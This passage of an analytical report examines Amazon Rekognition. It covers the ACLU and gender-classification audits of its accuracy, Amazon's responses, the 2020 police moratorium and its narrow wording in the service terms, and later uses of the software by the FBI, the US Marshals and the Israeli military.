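Rekognition wrongly matched 26 California legislators, including Phil Ting, the bill's sponsor. More than half of them were people of colour, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Facial Recognition Technology Falsely Identifies 26 California Legislators with Mugshots*. That is weaker evidence of a racial gap than the result for Congress, because California's legislature is more diverse and the ACLU didn't give the share of all its legislators who were people of colour. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Facial recognition technology falsely identifies famous athletes* reports that "nearly one-in-six" athletes were falsely matched, though 27 of 188 is closer to one in seven.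 It doesn't state the confidence threshold used.

Amazon accused the ACLU of "knowingly misusing and misrepresenting" Rekognition to make headlines, as quoted in Route Fifty's *Facial Recognition Software Incorrectly Flags 26 State Lawmakers as Criminals, ACLU Says* (2019). The complaint was stronger than it had been in 2018, because the ACLU now knew that Amazon recommended a 99 percent confidence threshold and still used 80 percent in its California test. Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, told Vice that 99 percent didn't reflect how police used the software, and cited Washington County. That justifies testing at a low threshold. But the ACLU could also have run the same photographs at 99 percent for a few dollars, which would have shown how much of the problem Amazon's advice solved.

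### Errors in guessing gender

Another widely cited test of Rekognition examined facial analysis rather than face search. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) measured how often commercial software wrongly guessed whether a face was male or female. It followed up Gender Shades, a 2018 audit in which Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru had named Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini wanted to know whether naming the companies had led them to improve. In August 2018 they retested all three and added Amazon and Kairos.

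They used portraits of members of parliament, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin, on a scale that dermatologists use. They checked whether the software gave the right gender for each face it detected. Rekognition was wrong for 8.66% of faces overall. It made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women. The table shows the gap between each company's best and worst group, in percentage points.

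| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies in the first audit had narrowed their gaps, while Amazon's gap in 2018 was about as wide as IBM's and Megvii's had been in 2017. There is no 2017 figure for Amazon, so the comparison can't show whether Rekognition had been improving.

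Wood responded the day after the findings became public, in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He mainly objected, correctly, that the audit had tested facial analysis and not face search, which uses different underlying technology and training data.

Buolamwini replied publicly, and Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarises her case. She argued that any system that analyses faces needs testing for bias, and that facial analysis and face search are related because both depend on detecting a face, which software has often failed to do with darker faces. She added that police can use gender to narrow a search. These are good reasons to test face search for the same bias, but they don't establish that Rekognition's face search had it.

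Wood also objected that the researchers had used an outdated version. He wrote that Amazon had tested the new one on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in how accurately it guessed gender. Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new version, and noted that Amazon hadn't described its test images well enough for anyone to check the result. Later evidence partly supports Wood. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon's gaps between groups had become smallest in gender classification. Because researchers had publicly audited Amazon on that task, the paper suggests that companies may fix only what outsiders test. If so, better results on gender would be little reassurance about the accuracy of face search.

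The two sides also disagreed about confidence scores. Wood complained that the researchers hadn't disclosed their threshold. They had taken whichever gender got the higher score, so every detected face counted. A company can lower its error rate by leaving out the faces that get low scores. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women after keeping only results with a confidence above 99%, while Raji and Buolamwini, counting all results, got 16.97%. Buolamwini also pointed out that software can give a wrong answer a high confidence score.

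In their 2019 open letter to Amazon, Anandkumar and other AI researchers also defended the audit. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* counted 26 signatories at first, including Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. POGO later counted 73. The signatories argued that Wood and Michael Punke, Amazon's head of public policy, had misrepresented both the study and the state of the technology. They also challenged Amazon's reliance on human review. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition* reported their warning that automation bias, the tendency to trust automated results more than they deserve, could cut short an officer's own analysis.

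### The missing government test

Better evidence on face matching came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, which tested 189 algorithms in 2019, covering most of the industry. For one-to-one matching, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates. One would expect software of this kind to produce the racial gap seen in the Congress test.

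Amazon did not submit Rekognition. Wood had explained in early 2019 that nobody could download the service and test it outside AWS, because it combined several models with Amazon's own storage and search systems. He argued that testing the parts separately wouldn't reproduce what customers used, and he offered to work with NIST on a suitable test. The explanation is plausible, but the public still had to rely on the ACLU's tests, which used a setting Amazon rejected, and Amazon's tests, which used data outsiders couldn't examine.

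These figures all describe software from 2018 and 2019, so they can't be taken as Rekognition's error rates in 2026. They can't show whether Amazon has since closed the racial gap or joined a later NIST evaluation. A useful test would have to use the current version, at the thresholds police choose and on images as poor as the ones they work from.

### If the software were accurate

The ACLU's objections always went beyond errors. Kade Crockford of its Massachusetts branch called face surveillance dangerous "when it doesn't work, and when it does". Snow told BuzzFeed News that police could use the technology to find out who attends protests, ICE could use it to monitor immigrants, and cities could track residents who weren't suspected of a crime. A more reliable system is also better for following people, and Snow said raising the threshold wouldn't solve the problem and "could exacerbate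 it".

This argument is in tension with the tests. By publicising false matches, the ACLU invited Amazon to reply that it would fix them. If Amazon succeeded, it would answer the most widely reported objection while making the surveillance more effective. Cagle tried to pre-empt that reply when he presented the California results, saying that "tweaking an algorithm" would not solve the problem. He argued that even perfect software would most burden the communities that police already watch most closely. Ting's bill added that the software could discourage undocumented people from talking to the police.

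Defenders of police use thought rules could deal with these dangers. The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued for protecting people from misuse rather than stopping use altogether, according to Biometric Update's *ITIF calls for constructive conversation on facial recognition*. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said a ban on all government use risked being "cruel in its humanitarian effect", and cited a police effort in New Delhi to find 5,000 missing children. But Delhi's High Court had questioned how well that project worked. Wood compared face search to detectives leafing through books of photographs, only much faster.

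The best evidence of a benefit comes from Washington County, where police credited Rekognition with dozens of arrests. They ran just over a thousand searches in 2018. Nobody has shown how many of those suspects detectives would have found without it, but the number of arrests is large enough to take seriously. Human review is also a real protection, because an officer who looks carefully at five suggested matches may reject them all, though automation bias weakens this protection.

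But human review protects people only from false matches, so it does nothing for a protester whom the software identifies correctly. The ACLU's second argument is therefore much stronger against live surveillance like Orlando's than against a search for one shoplifter in a file of mugshots. Rules could in principle forbid live surveillance and allow mugshot searches. Washington County adopted its rules only in April 2018, more than a year after it began using Rekognition. According to WHYY's *ACLU*, the rules let officers in the field use real-time face recognition on suspects who were unwilling or unable to identify themselves.

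## What the 2020 moratorium covers and what followed

In an unsigned, two-paragraph blog post on 10 June 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition technology. It named three organisations that could keep using Rekognition to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children: Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics. The company wrote that Congress "appears ready" to regulate the technology, and that it hoped a year would give lawmakers enough time.

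The post left out most of the practical details. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman who had questioned Amazon about Rekognition for nearly two years, said it was 102 words long. Six days after it appeared, Gomez (2020) wrote to Bezos to ask whether Amazon would stop selling Rekognition to police, whether existing contracts were affected, and whether the moratorium covered DHS and ICE. VentureBeat (2020) had already asked the company about federal agencies and got no comment.

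The moratorium is known to have affected few police forces. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University, searched public records and found only two American agencies using or testing Rekognition (Pisani and O'Brien, 2020, *Amazon bans police use of face recognition technology for a year*). Orlando had already dropped it, and Washington County responded to the announcement by suspending its use of facial recognition indefinitely. Garvie called Amazon's decision "an important symbolic step" but said it hardly changed American policing, because most agencies bought from less famous companies such as NEC and Idemia. She may have missed some customers, since AWS had never said how many police departments used the service (SiliconANGLE, 2020). But if Washington County's bill of $6 to $12 a month was typical, Amazon gave up very little revenue.

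### Why June 2020

Amazon didn't explain the timing of the moratorium. Jassy had defended police use only months earlier, and CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year* treated the moratorium as a change of course. Amazon also seems to have expected to keep its police customers well into 2020. In its 2022 proxy statement to shareholders, Amazon said it spent early 2020 consulting police customers and civil society groups about new rules for law enforcement use of Rekognition. It would have had little reason to do so if it was about to suspend those customers, so it probably decided quickly, in late May or June.

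The likeliest trigger for the moratorium was the protests against racism in policing that spread across the country after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May. Two days before Amazon's announcement, IBM told Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, condemned software used for "mass surveillance, racial profiling, violations of basic human rights and freedoms", as quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Amazon Halts Police Use of Facial Recognition Software for One Year* (2020). IBM's exit made Amazon look more isolated, and it also meant that one large rival would not take Amazon's police customers. The day after Amazon's post, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had not been selling the technology to police and had no plans to until there was a national law, according to the Business & Human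 Rights Resource Centre. The timing suggests that the three companies were responding to the same events.

Pending legislation is the only factor Amazon mentioned. Democrats in Congress had proposed a policing bill that would have limited federal officers' use of facial recognition and banned its use with body cameras. But Amazon had been asking for federal rules since at least 2019 and had sold Rekognition to police while it waited. The bill is therefore a better explanation for the length of the pause than for Amazon's decision to stop sales.

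The two years of campaigning don't explain the date either, because Amazon had refused the same demand throughout 2018 and 2019, but they help explain why protests about police violence led to a decision about Rekognition. If the ACLU hadn't released the police emails, far fewer people would have connected Amazon with policing. "It took two years for Amazon to get to this point," Nicole Ozer of the ACLU of Northern California said in an ACLU statement (2020). Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* also credited years of pressure from civil society and investors, though Amazon never said which of its critics it had listened to.

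Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, called the moratorium "nothing more than a public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*). Greer expected Amazon to spend the year making the software more accurate, then lobby for weak rules that would let it profit. Amazon declined to respond. The moratorium cost Amazon little and lacked details, both of which support Greer's description.

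On 18 May 2021, with no federal law in place, Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice", Reuters reported in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The company again gave no reason, according to Smith (2021), in *Amazon extends police ban on facial recognition technology*. The extension is some evidence that Amazon wanted more than to get through one bad month, since it could have let the moratorium lapse, though that would have brought bad publicity too. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU (2021) argued that the threats from police use were "identical" to those of a year before.

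### What the service terms leave out

The moratorium is written into the terms that AWS customers accept. In the version last updated on 11 May 2026, it covers use of Rekognition's "face comparison feature by police departments in connection with criminal investigations", but exempts searches that help to identify or locate missing persons.

This is much narrower than the blog post's wording, "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology". Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* checked archived copies of the terms. A copy from 24 June 2020 didn't mention the moratorium, and the limit to criminal investigations first appeared in a copy from 26 June, 16 days after the announcement. Amazon may have been adding details that didn't fit in the two-paragraph post. But it had declined to answer reporters' questions about the scope, while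 the ACLU and others were describing a halt to sales to "law enforcement".

AWS doesn't define "police departments". It does define "Law Enforcement Agency", as a government entity whose main purpose is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution, and it sets rules for such agencies when they use face comparison in criminal investigations:

- A trained person must examine the evidence before taking any action that could affect someone's civil liberties.
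- Staff who make such decisions must have training in facial recognition.
- Agencies may not keep a specific person under sustained surveillance without an independent review, such as a warrant, except in an emergency that threatens death or serious harm.
- They must publicly disclose how they use facial recognition.

AWS does not require a similarity threshold of 99, or any other threshold, in these rules.

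The moratorium would already forbid most of what the rules regulate if every law enforcement agency counted as a police department. The rules may be left over from early 2020, in which case they would matter again if Amazon lifted the moratorium. Or Amazon may think some agencies, such as the FBI, aren't police departments. AWS points agencies to an FBI statement as a model for their own disclosures, which fits the second explanation, but the company hasn't confirmed it.

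Under either reading, the moratorium does not cover most immigration enforcement. Deportation is a civil process in US law, so an ICE officer who used Rekognition to find someone to deport would not ordinarily be conducting a criminal investigation. The ICE investigators Amazon pitched Rekognition to in 2018 do conduct criminal investigations, so whether the moratorium covers their branch depends on what counts as a police department.

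| User and purpose | Does the moratorium apply? |
|---|---|
| Local police searching mugshots for a suspect | Yes |
| Local police looking for a missing person | No |
| Local police searching images for weapons or other objects | No |
| FBI searching for a suspect's face | Unclear |
| ICE looking for someone to deport | Probably not |
| Foreign police searching for a suspect's face | Apparently yes |
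| Foreign army | No |

The entry for foreign police is based on Amazon's account. Its executives say the company has kept the moratorium worldwide, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. Charles Forrest, a former employee, disputes this in a British lawsuit, alleging that Amazon sold Rekognition to police in the UK. Amazon says it doesn't let police use face comparison.

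### The FBI and the US Marshals

In January 2024 reporters noticed a new FBI entry, Project Tyr, in the Justice Department's public inventory of its AI projects. The project was in its "initiation" phase and would customise Rekognition to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in lawfully acquired images and videos. *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reports that FedScoop asked the department and Amazon whether the project gave the FBI access to facial recognition, and that neither answered the question. Duncan Neasham, an Amazon spokesman, replied that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false". He pointed out that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces, and said that nothing in the disclosure showed the FBI violating the moratorium.

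He was right on the published facts. Computer Weekly explained that Rekognition detects objects, such as a gun in a photograph, and compares faces through separate functions that need separate permissions. The phrase "other identifying information" could include faces, but it could equally mean a number plate or a tattoo. Matt Cagle of the ACLU of Northern California made his criticism conditional, saying that if Amazon was providing face recognition to the department, that would raise serious questions about whether the company had broken its promise.

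Computer Weekly then asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, whether it had blocked the FBI from using the face functions, and whether local police could use them through the FBI. The spokesperson repeated the earlier statement and pointed to the service terms. If the FBI was only looking for weapons, Amazon could have answered "yes" to the first question without losing anything, so its failure to do so suggests that it wanted to keep the option of selling face comparison to federal agencies. Nextgov had reported in 2019 that the FBI was testing Rekognition's face matching on surveillance video, in a pilot that began in 2018, though the FBI objected to some of the coverage.

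The US Marshals Service, which handles federal prisoners, is a clearer test of the moratorium because its plan does involve faces. According to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, the Justice Department's 2025 inventory lists Rekognition as a tool the Marshals are considering. The software would index the faces already in their prisoner records, then search each new prisoner's face against them to avoid creating a second record for the same person. Washington County used the same technique. The department classed the project as high-impact but left every risk management field blank. AWS didn't comment on whether the moratorium applied. It probably doesn't, because the terms refer to criminal investigations and checking a prisoner's record at intake is administrative.

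A false match here could attach one prisoner's history to another, but the Marshals would have the person in front of them and could check other records, such as fingerprints. This use is therefore less dangerous than searching for an unknown suspect. It still involves a law enforcement agency searching a file of prisoners' faces with Rekognition, which most readers of the 2020 announcement would have thought Amazon had ruled out.

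### The Israeli military's photographs

On 16 November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024, for use with Rekognition. The investigation, by Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham, was based on leaked documents and interviews with military sources. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* says the department responsible was Rolling Stone, which keeps a large database of photographs of people in Gaza and the West Bank. It also says that early in the war the military used Rekognition to look for hostages abducted on 7 October 2023 and for people it suspected of terrorism.

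An AWS spokesperson told the Guardian that the company had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. The spokesperson also denied that soldiers had worked from Amazon's Tel Aviv offices and said their visits were routine customer meetings. The military told The Jerusalem Post that it doesn't comment on contracts or services related to operational needs.

BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a brief based on reporting by Haaretz, says it is unclear whether the system ever became operational or where all the images came from. The documents don't establish which thresholds the military used, whether anyone reviewed the matches, or whether Rekognition led to any particular arrest, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. The thresholds matter even more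 if soldiers searched the photographs as one collection, because it would have been nearly 12 times the size of Washington County's.

According to The Jerusalem Post, Rolling Stone had notified Amazon of the upload, which was for a facial recognition project. This detail of the investigation is hard to reconcile with AWS's reply, because Amazon could have known what the photographs were for even if it couldn't see them. AWS's standard terms also let it ask customers for information to verify that they are following the rules, although a government contract may differ. Jassy's 2018 promise to cut off customers who violate people's rights means little unless Amazon asks for that information.

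None of this breached the moratorium, which covers police departments but not armies. AWS's rules on human review and sustained surveillance don't apply either, because they cover only agencies whose main purpose is fighting crime. A sheriff in Oregon therefore faces tighter restrictions on Rekognition than an army in a war zone, although the army's mistakes could be far more serious.

Amazon Worker Intifada, a group of current and former employees, responded with a petition asking Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to Israel, to investigate how customers including the Israeli government and ICE use Rekognition, and to promise not to retaliate against workers who discuss the matter. By 20 November, 248 employees had signed it and a separate public petition had 548 signatures, according to *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders,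 2026), an article in an activist outlet that relies on the organisers. The employee count is more than twice the number who had signed the Rekognition letter in June 2018, but a tiny fraction of the workforce.

The organisers object that the moratorium left out ICE, the FBI and Palantir, and accuse Amazon of using it to keep critics quiet while selling to larger customers. But Ahmed Shahrour, an organiser Amazon had fired, also cited the moratorium as a reason to think that Amazon gives way under pressure. He said workers had delivered their demands on Israel three times between 2021 and 2023, with as many as 1,700 signatures, and Amazon had done nothing. The moratorium followed weeks of national protest, so it is weak evidence that a petition alone would work.

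### Where the three demands stand

Amazon has met most of the employees' demand as it applies to local police. The moratorium on searching for suspects was still in the service terms in May 2026, nearly six years after it began, and Washington County, the best-known customer, had stopped using Rekognition. But the employees asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement, with no exception for federal agencies. Amazon also made no permanent commitment and could end the moratorium by deleting a clause from the terms.

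**Palantir and ICE.** There is no public sign that Amazon has dropped Palantir or any other partner because of its work for ICE. Employees were still objecting in 2025, when the staff group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice (AECJ) launched its *AI Open Letter* to Jassy, by then Amazon's chief executive. In it, more than 1,000 employees describe Amazon as a major provider of cloud services to DHS and Palantir, and say that it powers mass deportation. This is almost the same complaint that led to the 2018 demand. The letter also includes objections to carbon emissions and job losses, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people signed because of ICE. The evidence it cites for the deportation claim is an old MIT Technology Review article, from October 2018. FedScoop found that DHS's more recent AI inventory lists Palantir tools, but a list of tools doesn't show whose servers they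 run on.

ICE got face recognition without Amazon. DHS confirmed in January 2026 that ICE's face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, uses NEC's technology, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. ICE has no contract with NEC because Customs and Border Protection owns and operates the matching software, according to the DHS inventory. If Amazon had refused to serve ICE, the agency would therefore probably still have obtained the technology.

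Amazon hasn't published a list of its police customers or of the companies that support them. When BuzzFeed News asked after a New York City Council hearing whether Amazon worked with ICE, the company declined to say (*Amazon Won't Say It Doesn't Work With ICE*). Gomez had asked in February 2019 for records of every law enforcement agency using Rekognition, and he was still asking in June 2020. In November 2026 the AWS spokesperson told the Guardian that "we do not discuss our relationship" with customers "without their consent".

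Amazon has instead made the agencies responsible for disclosure. Under the service terms, a law enforcement agency that uses Rekognition for criminal investigations must publicly describe how it uses facial recognition and its safeguards. That could help a defendant find out whether the local police run face searches at all. But the agency decides what to include and needn't name Rekognition. Without the customer list that the employees asked for, nobody can check whether every agency has complied. The public learned of the FBI and Marshals projects from the Justice Department's inventory, which an executive order requires, and of the Israeli project from a leak.
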